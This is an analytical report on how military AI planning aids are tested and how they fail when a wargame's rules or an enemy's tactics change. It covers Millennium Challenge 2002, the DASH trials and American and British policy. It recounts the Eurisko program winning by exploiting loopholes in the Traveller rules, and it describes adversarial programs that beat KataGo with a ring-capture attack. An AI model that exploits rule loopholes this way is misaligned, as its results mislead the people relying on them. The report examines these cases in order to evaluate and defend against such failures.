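Kernan replied at a Pentagon briefing on 17 September, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He distinguished an exercise, which tests how well forces carry out existing doctrine, from an experiment, which tests a new idea. Testing the idea required certain events to happen. The large transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours because they were needed for the war in Afghanistan, and the troops had about 17 days in all. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere, but Kernan could do neither. He pointed out that Van Riper knew the timetable well enough to exploit it.

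He also offered an explanation for the losses. The real ships taking part had to stay in narrow training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated ships to match. This put the fleet within sight of Red's shore instead of beyond the horizon, where the Navy would normally have fought. The staff also switched off the model of the ships' defences because it could not handle heavy civilian traffic and had begun firing at commercial aircraft and ships.

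If Kernan was right, the ten-minute battle resulted partly from bad mechanics. Van Riper's report describes a different fault, in which the linked models prevented some of Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare reassessed the battle and removed every hit by an air-launched missile, which reduced the number of ships lost by one. This is good evidence that this fault mattered little, but the reassessment did not move the fleet back over the horizon or turn its defences on, and nobody published a run that did.

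The obvious next step was to correct the misplaced ships' positions and run the battle again, but the controllers overruled the result instead. Kernan said he would prefer to test concepts in simulation, where the staff can stop, reset and try again. The live troops made that difficult in July 2002, but the controllers could have rerun the simulated battle after the troops went home.

In an interview with Jones, Micah Zenko, who has written a book on red teams, defended refloating the fleet because the live exercises could not have continued realistically without it. He also called Van Riper's specific criticisms "devastating". These judgements are compatible because restoring the fleet can be justified for training without treating its later success as a finding of the wargame.

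How much the scripting matters depends on which claim the exercise is used to support. Blue's commander planned a landing while flying across the United States, linked to more than 400 planners and commanders, and lost contact for only about 15 minutes. Scripting Red does little to weaken that result, which concerns radios and software, but it badly weakens any claim that the new concept defeats an enemy who adapts. Kernan denied fixing the outcome, and the fact that only two of the four main concepts went forward for approval supports him. He said that the other two, including the one about predicting an enemy's reactions, weren't ready. Van Riper accepted that the event might have helped to develop some procedures. But the official report, as quoted by Jones, called the loss of the carrier group "moderately unsuccessful", which understates a defeat that would have ended the operation.

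The exercise would also be misleading as training data. In the records after 29 July, Red's air defences switch on, take losses and stop operating before a landing. A planner trained on those records would learn to expect the same from a real enemy.

### Eurisko and the Traveller tournaments

In 1981, a computer program similarly shocked a group of hobby gamers. In the fleet tournament for Traveller, a science-fiction game, each player spent an imaginary trillion credits on designing warships. Players chose about 50 features for each ship, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships. Battles involved few tactical decisions, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

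Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford University, entered a fleet designed with his program Eurisko. The program stored rules of thumb, tried them out and wrote new ones. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game, such as "armor" and "missile", and an ordinary starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko altered the fleet, fought the new version against the old one in simulation and looked for differences that explained the result. It turned those differences into design rules to guide the next changes. Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing, and Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports about 10,000 simulated battles.

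Eurisko's winning fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons instead of one large gun. Nearly every other player fielded about 20 big ships, and the game's designers had reached the same choice using a mathematical model. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5, leaving 81 against 15. After the fourth exchange, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had 1.

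Some of the fleet's advantages came from oddities in the rules. A hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, and the ship fought on as before. Most ships also carried a single laser to absorb damage. One tiny ship was almost impossible to hit, so in a losing battle it could hold the line alone while the rest of the fleet withdrew, repaired itself and came back. Lenat explained this to the opponent in the final, who did some calculations and surrendered.

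The organisers then changed the rules. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) is a draft list of changes for the next season. Missiles, which had weighed nothing and never run out, would have weight and a limited supply. An attacker who threw a twelve would always have a chance against a ship that was otherwise impossible to hit. A single battery would no longer survive several hits, which removed the reason for carrying the lone laser. Repairs during a battle would be banned. Lenat confirms that the organisers adopted the ban on repairs, and says that the changes as a whole cancelled most of his fleet's unusual features.

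Eurisko won again in 1982, with a fleet that was almost the opposite of its first. Most of the ships were very fast and had no armour. Many of the old design rules were now illegal or useless, but some general ones still applied. The most useful was that the best choice in this game was usually close to an extreme but not at it, such as 96 ships out of a possible 100.

Lenat may have had more notice of the rule changes than the story usually implies. He told Johnson that the final rules appeared only "a week or so" before the tournament, and that a week would not have been enough in the first year. But a copy of Housman's draft, in a computer directory marked with Lenat's initials, is dated 4 February 1982, five months before the July event. If Lenat's group was reading it then, most of the changes would have been familiar by the time the late announcement settled which ones would apply.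 Two other people, identified only by their initials, also commented on the draft, working through its loopholes line by line.

The program also had help from Lenat, who went through its output about every 12 hours of machine time, deleted rules he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first victory and the program 40%, and said that neither could have won without the other. Nearly everything known about the two victories comes from him, and nobody repeated the work with a different person supervising the program.

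The 1982 result is encouraging for AI planning aids, within limits. General lessons from the old rules shortened the search under the new ones, with the help of a person who could tell which lessons to drop. But unlike an army whose convoys start disappearing, Lenat knew that the rules had changed, had them in writing and could run thousands of practice battles before the first real one.

The organisers asked Lenat not to enter a third time, and said that they would end the tournament if he did and won.

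### A real weakness or a flaw in the game?

Lenat described the program's discoveries as loopholes arising from fine details of the rules, and he did not claim to have learned anything about naval warfare. He thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because human players tended to build whatever would have worked in real life.

To tell a loophole from a real weakness, an analyst can find the rule that made the move succeed and check whether it holds outside the game. The crew of 101 clearly fails this test, since no real ship loses 270 people from a crew of 370 but only one from a crew of 101. The swarm of cheap missile ships is harder to judge, because navies do worry about large numbers of small attackers. But the swarm's missiles in this game were weightless and unlimited, so its victories are weak evidence about real fleets, even if the idea is sound.

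Van Riper's attack also combined realistic tactics with quirks of the software. His couriers and signal lamps were realistic, because a real commander can send a messenger by motorcycle without an eavesdropper hearing anything. The fleet's position was a quirk, but the ships' disabled defences are harder to classify. Kernan said that real ships would not fire on commercial traffic as the simulated ones did, but in 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Gulf, killing 290 people. The model was crude, but a crowded sea does make it harder for a ship to defend itself.

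When argument cannot settle the matter, the analyst can change the suspect rule and play the move again. Suppose that a planner in the convoy example learns to send trucks north one at a time, and the simulated loss rate falls from 0.50 to 0.05. An analyst finds that the simulated drone attacks only groups of five or more, because a programmer wanted to save computing time. When the analyst removes that rule, the loss rate returns to 0.50, which shows that the tactic worked only because of the programmer's shortcut. It would be a real finding if reports from the road showed that Red's crews also ignored single trucks, perhaps because they had few munitions.

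A flaw in a game is still worth reporting, because the planner will keep exploiting it until someone fixes it, and every plan that depends on it will look better than it is.

### Software that searches for unexpected moves

Playing a game thousands of times and keeping whatever wins, as Eurisko did, is now a common way to look for surprises. In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a programme called Gamebreaker. It asked research teams to apply AI to existing video games, measure how evenly matched the sides were, and find the new capabilities, tactics or rule changes that would most upset the balance. A games company would use this information to keep play fair, while a military planner would use it to create an imbalance or prevent an enemy from creating one. These aims are not evidence that the programme's tools achieved them.

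The British project's tool, Red Force Response, is meant to show Blue's planners what Red might do to them. In the air scenario described by Chance and colleagues, Blue's armour advances on two bridges under the protection of surface-to-air missiles, and Red must destroy the armour before it captures the bridges. Red has strike aircraft, fighters, aircraft for attacking air defences and one electronic-warfare aircraft. After 17,587 training episodes, the software had a 91 per cent chance of winning against a stronger Blue force. Training and evaluation together took about 16 hours.

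The 91 per cent applies to one scenario in a medium-detail simulator that uses generic weapons and doesn't model fuel, fatigue or morale. A planner could still use it as a warning that Blue's plan has a weakness. To learn whether the weakness is real, someone would have to trace the winning moves back to the rules, as with the trucks that travelled alone.

The project also tried to encourage originality. In its coastal scenario, a second neural network predicted what would happen next, and the software received a small reward whenever the prediction was wrong. This "curiosity" reward drew the software towards situations it had not yet seen, and shrank as they became familiar. To keep the exploration relevant, the developers penalized any unit that strayed too far from the battle area. This also discouraged the software from finding a wide detour outside that area, even if that was the best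 move.

Such an agent can invent something if a new sequence of permitted actions counts as an invention. In the air scenario, each unit could do five things: move one cell north, south, east or west, or use its weapon or countermeasure. The battle lasted an hour in steps of ten seconds, which gives each unit 360 decisions and about 10²⁵¹ possible sequences. Nobody could examine more than a tiny fraction of these, and some of the best may be sequences no officer would consider. Software trained to attack strong Go programs has found weaknesses in this way without changing the rules of Go.

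However, none of those 10²⁵¹ sequences includes sending a courier. The software cannot flash a lamp from a control tower, hide missiles on a merchant ship or pretend to negotiate, because nobody gave it those actions. More training or a larger curiosity reward will not add them. Unlike the software, Van Riper could describe an action in words and ask the controllers to work out its effects, so they learned of the action even when they refused to allow it.

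A language model could similarly suggest couriers because it has read about them, and an umpire could then decide the result. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. The five-action limit, for example, comes from that agent and its simulator. A language model's suggestions are limited in a different way, because they draw on what people have already written, and a proposal in words has no tested result until someone supplies the mechanics.

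Red teams will probably use more of this software soon. Losey (2026), in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, reports a talk on 30 November 2026 by Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the US Department of the Air Force. Niewood said that the department planned to use the same AI tools for Red as for Blue, but warned that adversaries may think differently and accept different limits on what their technology may do. The plan is somewhat at odds with the warning, because if one model proposes Blue's plan and a copy of it plays Red, the copy is likely to miss the same actions as the original. Using a different model for Red would reduce the overlap, and so would a human Red player who is allowed to propose moves outside the game's listed options.

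### How long a planner's assumptions last

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly such omissions can matter. Both armies relied on jamming the radio links between small drones and their pilots. Russia then began to field drones that trail a thin optical fibre instead of using a radio link, and by the spring of 2025 both sides were using them in large numbers. A planner that assumed a convoy's jammer would stop half of all drones would have been wrong about the fibre-optic ones. The fibre can snag, however, and its length limits how far the drone can fly. Both sides also hung netting over supply roads, which changed the odds for convoys again.

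On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. It used small, short-range drones that it had hidden in trucks and driven close to the runways. A planning aid that measured the threat to each base by its distance from Ukrainian territory would have rated the most remote bases as nearly safe.

These examples do not establish an average interval between changes. Soldiers and drone makers usually speak of weeks or months, but these are impressions, and the pace varies along the front. A planning staff can still calculate how quickly its assumptions would go out of date at a given pace. Suppose, for illustration, that important changes arrive at random and on average every eight weeks. The chance that an assumption is still valid after *t* weeks is then e^(−t/8), which is 61 per cent after four weeks, 37 per cent after eight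 and 4 per cent after six months.

Not every change affects every decision. A northern loss rate of 0.25, for example, would still have favoured the north. If only one change in four is large enough to alter the choice, such changes come 32 weeks apart on average, and the chance that the recommendation still holds after six months rises to 44 per cent. A staff should therefore review the figures that most affect its choices more often than the rest.

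Fast change also limits what the staff can learn from experience. The earlier estimate of 0.10 for the northern route was based on 20 convoys. At one convoy a week, collecting those records takes 20 weeks. If conditions change every eight weeks on average, there is only an 8 per cent chance that they stayed the same throughout, so the estimate would usually mix convoys that faced the old threat with convoys that faced the new one. Using only the last four weeks would reduce the mixing, but four convoys are far too few to tell a loss rate of 0.10 from one of 0.30. Even at the higher rate, all four would arrive about one time in four.

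## How have military AI planning aids been tested so far, and what does policy require?

If the assumptions behind a plan can become outdated within weeks, a good test of a planning aid would change some of them during the trial. Public tests have mostly measured how fast the software plans and how many of its plans would work. The most detailed results come from three experiments the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming).

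### The DASH experiments

In the first experiment, a mixed staff of Americans and Canadians worked through a combat scenario without AI, then through a similar one with tools that programmers had written during the two-week event. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that, according to the Air Force's initial results, the staff made decisions seven times faster with the tools, dealt with twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the programme, said that the machines' errors were "on par with human error".

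The staff always used the AI second, after practising on a similar scenario, so practice may explain part of the increase in valid solutions, though practice alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed. The organisers could have separated the effect of practice from that of the AI by having half the staff start with the AI.

DASH 2 tested a narrower task, choosing the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. Six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools for it. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports the results as described by Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme. Human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, about 400 times the rate. But Claude said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely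 viable". The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather.

The official account sounds more favourable. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as the human staff. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

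The two accounts are compatible, because human plans also fail and the 70 per cent describes only one case. The more than 90 per cent is an estimate of how a corrected tool would have performed, and Henley does not report a second trial. If the developers found the fault by studying the failed plans, they would need a new set of problems to show that the correction works in general.

The speed figures also leave out the time a person needs to check the plans. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 per cent of these were valid, about 90 of every 300 would be invalid, and someone would have to find them. If an officer needed two minutes to check each plan, checking the ten that the software wrote in eight seconds would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three of their own. The software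 would still take less time per plan, about two minutes against more than five, but it would be less than three times as fast.

DASH 3 produced the strongest result for the software. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan whole sequences of actions for tasks such as carrying out an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met that standard.

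Henley does not say how many plans the evaluators judged. If the percentages are simple shares of those plans, there were at least 29 machine plans and 21 human ones. Even with numbers that small, chance would rarely produce so wide a gap. The comparison itself is a bigger problem, because the Air Force compared the best of several tools with the people as a group. It published no figures for the other tools or for the best human crew, so the result shows that at least one tool made fewer errors than people typically did.

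Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers chose problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified approximations of their usual data. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force could carry out.

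### No rule change in the published trials

None of the published accounts of DASH describes a rule change during a trial. The closest case was the weather in DASH 3. The simulation could not fully represent it, so the organisers manually announced effects such as closed airfields and delays, a method called "white carding". A closed airfield removes some available actions, but Henley does not say whether any closure came after planning had begun, or how the tools dealt with it.

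The people and the software in DASH 3 received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets with the chance that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered some of this under pressure, while the best tools retained all of it. A tool that can process 20 pages of unfamiliar figures might also be able to process an announced change to them. But the developers of the best tool had first converted the data to a common format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages. After a change during a battle, somebody might have to repeat that work in minutes.

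Perfect recall of a briefing doesn't help a planner once the briefing is wrong. In the invented convoy example, a planner whose briefing gives a northern loss rate of 0.10 will send every convoy north. An evaluator who uses the same briefing will mark those plans as valid, even after Red's drone has raised the rate to 0.50. To catch the mistake, the evaluator needs the updated rate, which the planner does not have.

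### Planning aids in headquarters and at war

Thunderforge is a larger project for the headquarters that plan whole campaigns. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced it in March 2025. Defense One (2025) reports that the contract went to Scale AI, working with Anduril and Microsoft, and that the first users would be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the software is meant to draft operations plans, simulate courses of action automatically and compare their risks. The Indo-Pacific command later planned to use it in part of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. An official there told reporters that this was the command's first use of such tools (Defense One, *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*).

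These accounts describe what the software is for. Scale AI's *Thunderforge AI for American Defense* says the software's agents will always work under human oversight, which is a commitment about how people will use it, not a test result. A test would have to compare staffs planning with and without the software, as the DASH experiments did, and judge how good their plans are as well as how quickly they produce them.

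The US military used AI on a much larger scale in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 air campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

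These numbers measure output. To judge the software, an analyst would also need to know how many of the targets were wrong and how many the staff would have found without it. Choosing targets is only part of planning. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that Maven's designers built it for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions and keeping aircraft out of each other's way. Even so, the Pentagon's records of the campaign may contain useful evidence about rule changes. At the illustrative rate of one important change every eight weeks, a 38-day period has about an even chance of containing at least one.

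A Marine Corps tournament called Mindgame tests AI as an opponent. It runs from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and no results had appeared in its first few days. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, reports that service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply to play. Players fight simulated battles with drone swarms and carrier groups in Command Professional Edition, the military version of a commercial wargame. Their AI opponent, supplied by the company Strategy Robot, follows no script and revises its plans as the player acts. Another program, based on a language model, discusses each player's mistakes with them afterwards.

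Four months of play against many people should show whether the AI copes with changes in an opponent's behaviour. The announcement mentions no changes to the mechanics, so the tournament may not show how the AI would cope if, for example, a missile's range suddenly doubled.

The Marine Corps announcement says the tournament will help bring "Super Intelligence" into wargaming. Researchers usually reserve that term for a system far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration now prefers it as a name for AI in general. The term therefore doesn't indicate how capable a system is in American documents from late 2026. Eliahu Niewood, the Air Force official whose talk Losey reported, shortened it to "SI".

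The Air Force's plans for wargames go further than Mindgame. In November 2025 it asked companies for information on systems in which AI agents would represent "every entity" and could play with or against people, or against each other. Niewood also suggested giving agents the personalities of commanders, because the Air Force does not know how to represent the fog of war even for its own side. Such agents would make a battle less predictable, but the game could still use an outdated table of missile ranges.

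### Does weapons policy cover planning aids?

The main American policy on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, currently published as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, and defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A planner that recommends convoy routes falls outside this definition, as does an aid that recommends air strikes, as long as a person chooses among its plans and gives the orders. Trials such as DASH would probably be exempt anyway, since a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the directive does not apply to science and technology work, including field experiments.

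CSIS argues that the directive should also cover the software that directs weapons. It proposes including any agent, in a munition or a command system, that can select and engage targets without a human operator. This would cover a fully automatic version of Maven but not an aid whose plans need a person's approval. But CSIS then says in the same paper that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. A planning aid might well meet that test, because strike plans are intended to kill and a bad route can get a convoy's drivers killed. The Pentagon would have to choose between the two versions before a developer could know which rules to follow.

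Parts of the directive would suit planning aids even if it does not bind them. According to AGORA's copy of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, operators need feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching its functions off. For the convoy planner, useful feedback would include how old each loss rate is and how many convoys it is based on.

Before the Pentagon revised its autonomous weapons policy in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* asked it to define how its senior reviewers should treat a retrained machine-learning model. Retraining a planner after a rule change may alter its behavior even on problems the change did not affect, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

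### The 2026 memorandum and other requirements

A broader American policy does cover planning aids. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, applies to all AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt. It requires testing and asks for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A robust system maintains "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Controllability means that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

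These definitions describe the problem of rule changes well, but they set no standard for passing. A convoy planner that still sends everything north after the drone appears has maintained a level of performance, even though half the convoys are lost. The memorandum does not specify whether that level is acceptable or how soon the people monitoring the planner should notice the losses.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This matters for language-model planners because a vendor's update can change the plans they produce even when nothing in the war has changed. An agency that knows about an update in advance can test the new version before using it.

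The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, but no updated text appeared to be public by early December. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. The White House will review these methods before any publication, and some may be classified. A planned test range for national security AI depends on funding from Congress.

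The Pentagon also has fewer people to do this testing than it once did. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its independent test office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to cut its staff to 46, about half its previous size. The office checks whether major systems work under realistic conditions before the services field them widely. It may never review a planning aid that a command buys as ordinary software.

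Congress has focused more on human control than on test methods. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require systems to allow supervision by human operators, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also write into law the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never had a clear definition.

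Britain's equivalent is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It covers AI in defence generally, so whether a planner counts as a weapon matters less. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, cites version 1.1, dated 13 November 2024, for the British standard of "appropriate human oversight". What is appropriate depends on the context, which gives commanders flexibility but leaves testers with little to measure. For example, an officer who approves 50 plans an hour and one who spends an hour on a single plan could both claim that their oversight is appropriate.

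### Faster fielding or more testing?

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay is also risky. CSIS says that Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement, so "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". It calls for American forces to gain experience in their own exercises and to evaluate the systems systematically after each mission. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, examined how AI could help supply ammunition to Army artillery units and plan daily air operations. They concluded that both processes could become faster and more flexible and need fewer people, without losing quality or human judgement. This is a projection from case studies, but it concerns ordinary staff work, where an error is often easier to correct than a mistaken strike.

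The January 2026 *AI Acceleration Strategy* put much of this argument into practice. Kane and Chaudhry report that it created a board with the power to waive testing requirements not set by law, and required the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release. In May, the Pentagon raised the number of companies that could supply such models to its most secret networks from one to eight.

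Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of old barriers but argue that the Pentagon has not expanded its capacity for evaluation to match. They say a single test before fielding is no longer enough, because generative models do many tasks and change constantly, whereas older military AI did one task and stayed the same. They also expect rushed testing to eventually slow adoption, because operators will avoid a system if nobody knows how it fails. The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily.

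Some of their evidence is weaker than the argument it supports. They cite a benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, but it dates from 2025 and developers have since replaced the models it tested. Answering such questions is also a different task from planning with a supplied briefing, as the DASH 3 tools did. They also say that the June memorandum requires new models within a month, but that 30-day deadline comes from the January strategy. The memorandum's public text requires them only "without delay". They are right that the memorandum names no single office to assure that AI systems work, though it names the officials who must write the test methods.

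Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum as part of a turn towards caution. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) feared the opposite. A week after the memorandum was signed, he asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing. The memorandum supports both readings because it orders rapid deployment and rigorous testing in the same section. Which takes priority will depend largely on the updated directive and the test methods.

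The convoy example shows that the disagreement depends on how quickly staff notice when a planner starts to fail. Suppose that, without a planner, Blue's staff would split its convoys evenly between the two routes and lose 20 in 100. An untested planner sends everything north and loses only 10, so delaying its use for testing means losing 10 more convoys in every 100. After the drone arrives, the even split loses 40 in 100 and the planner loses 50. If the drone arrives after the first 100 convoys, early fielding reduces Blue's total losses only if the staff notices the problem and stops following the planner within the next 100.

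Longer testing before fielding would not be enough, because a test cannot include a drone that nobody has thought of yet. At an illustrative pace of one important change every eight weeks on average, the assumptions behind a test have a 59 per cent chance of still holding after 30 days and a 4 per cent chance after six months. This favours short tests that staff repeat whenever the war or the software changes. Generating plans for these tests would take little computing time, since the DASH 2 tools produced thousands in an hour. Finding enough qualified people to judge them would be harder.

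## What happens to a planner built for fixed rules when the rules change?

The published trials of planning aids describe no rule changes, so most evidence on how planners cope with them comes from games, puzzles and ordinary computer work. Much of it concerns systems simpler or older than the best of late 2026. How planners fail is easier to establish, because their failures follow from how each kind of planner works.

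### How each kind of planner fails

In the invented convoy example, a learned policy's only input is that a convoy is waiting. This input is the same before and after Red's drone arrives, so the policy's output is also the same, such as north with a probability of 0.99. Losing convoys does not change the policy once training is over. Even if the developers restarted training on real convoys, the policy would at first send only about one in 100 south, which would provide little data on the better route.

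A search planner computes a new answer each time, but its forward model still uses the outdated value of 0.10. More computing time makes its estimate more precise but no closer to the true value of 0.50.

Search can also make an error in the model more harmful. Suppose a planner compares 20 routes, and an outdated figure makes one of them look the safest. A planner that ranks the routes by their figures will choose that route every time, while an officer picking at random would choose it only 5% of the time.

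A language model may restate a changed rule correctly and then write the plan that normally goes with the old one. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) calls this "reasoning rigidity". Its test set contains well-known mathematical problems and puzzles with small changes to their conditions. Models such as OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-32B sometimes understood the changed condition and still gave the familiar solution. A planner with this fault could describe Red's drone accurately and still recommend the northern route.

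### What the wrong plan costs

If the planner stays north after the drone arrives, Blue's staff will see 40 more losses in every 100 convoys than the planner forecast, but changing routes would prevent only 20 of them. The table compares this case with three others, all invented.

| What changes | Forecast losses in 100 | Actual losses going north | Losses on the better route | Avoidable losses |
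|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| North rises to 0.25 | 10 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| North rises to 0.50 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| South falls to 0.02 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The gap between forecast and actual losses is a poor guide to how many convoys a better plan would save. If the loss rate in the north rises to 0.25, losses are two and a half times the forecast, but north is still the right choice. If Red instead withdraws from the south and the loss rate there falls to 0.02, the northern convoys still arrive as often as forecast. Nobody has a reason to complain, but Blue loses eight more convoys in every 100 than it would by sending them south.

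The planner never uses the south, so Blue would have to send some convoys there deliberately to discover the improvement. While the southern rate is still 0.30, sending one convoy in 20 that way means losing one extra convoy in every 100. Blue would also learn slowly, since even at the old rate five convoys in a row would get through about 17 per cent of the time. Sending scouts or empty trucks would put less at risk, but someone has to decide to do it, because a planner that counts only delivered supplies will never recommend it.

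### Go, Dota 2 and real wargames

By 2020, software had beaten leading human players at Go, *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2*, and Dstl wanted to know how much of this success would carry over to wargames. Goodman and colleagues compared these and other games with military ones on 14 features. A Go player has at most 361 possible moves, whereas one side in *Flashpoint Campaigns* gives orders to dozens of units at once, with more than ten billion possible combinations. *StarCraft II* and *Dota 2* are more like wargames than Go is, because players act continuously and cannot see everything the enemy is doing.

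The 14 features include how much the scenario and objectives vary, but not whether the rules change during play. The most impressive systems had all learned from huge numbers of simulated games, which requires a simulator that already has the right rules. Goodman and colleagues estimate that training one system for chess, Go and shogi cost more than $250,000, and that the StarCraft II work cost several million dollars, including staff. Computing has become much cheaper since then, but a developer who retrains from scratch after every rule change still pays for the training each time.

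They also describe a common shortcut, letting the AI choose among scripts such as "take cover" or "seek high ground" instead of controlling every movement. This can make learning or planning faster by orders of magnitude, but it makes the AI less flexible. That loss of flexibility may matter more after a rule change. If Red's drones can now find soldiers under trees, a script that sends soldiers to the nearest wood becomes dangerous, and the AI cannot rewrite it.

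OpenAI's *Dota 2* project is the best-known case of developers adapting a large learned policy to real rule changes. OpenAI trained the system, OpenAI Five, from June 2018 until April 2019, when it beat the world champions. During those ten months, the game's publisher kept releasing new versions, and OpenAI kept enlarging the network and adding parts of the game it had left out. OpenAI handled these changes with more than 20 operations it called surgery. When a new version gave the network more information to take in, the engineers connected the new inputs with a weight of zero, so the network at first behaved exactly as before. It then learned to use the inputs through further training. The engineers introduced each new version of the game gradually, starting with a small share of the practice games and increasing it until the new version had replaced the old one.

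OpenAI later trained a second copy from scratch in the final version of the game. This took two months and about a fifth of the original's computing, and the new copy beat the original in more than 98 per cent of their games. The new copy also used settings that OpenAI had spent months improving, so behaviour learned in older versions may explain only part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that a staff should use a patched planner only as a stopgap while training a replacement.

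OpenAI could practise on each new version of the game as often as it liked, as Lenat could with the revised Traveller rules. But engineers facing an enemy's new drone would first have to guess how it works, and further training would then fit the planner to that guess.

Attacks on Go programs show that a planner can fail when only the opponent changes. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, combines a learned network with search. Beginning in 2022, researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo running at settings that made it stronger than any human. In the most effective attack, KataGo formed a large ring of stones around a small enemy group. The attacker then slowly surrounded the ring, and KataGo responded too late to save the stones. More search time weakened the attack but did not stop it.

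Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. A typical opponent would never play this way, because it works poorly against anyone who sees the threat to the ring. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so its training games had rarely included such positions.

In 2024, the researchers tested three defences: a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve, and a Go program they built on a different type of network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but none withstood a new attacker trained against the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. Developers of a military planner should therefore be cautious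 about claiming to have fixed a weakness by training on examples of it, and they need to let someone attack the repaired version.

### Fixed strategies under 25 rule changes

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* that superhuman scores usually reflect long optimisation in a fixed environment, not an ability to adapt quickly. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) provide the most systematic measurement of what happens to strategies that do not adapt, in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*. They ran simple game-playing programs under changed rules without altering the programs' strategies. Their work follows a DARPA programme on novelty, which AI researchers use to mean a change outside what a system was designed for.

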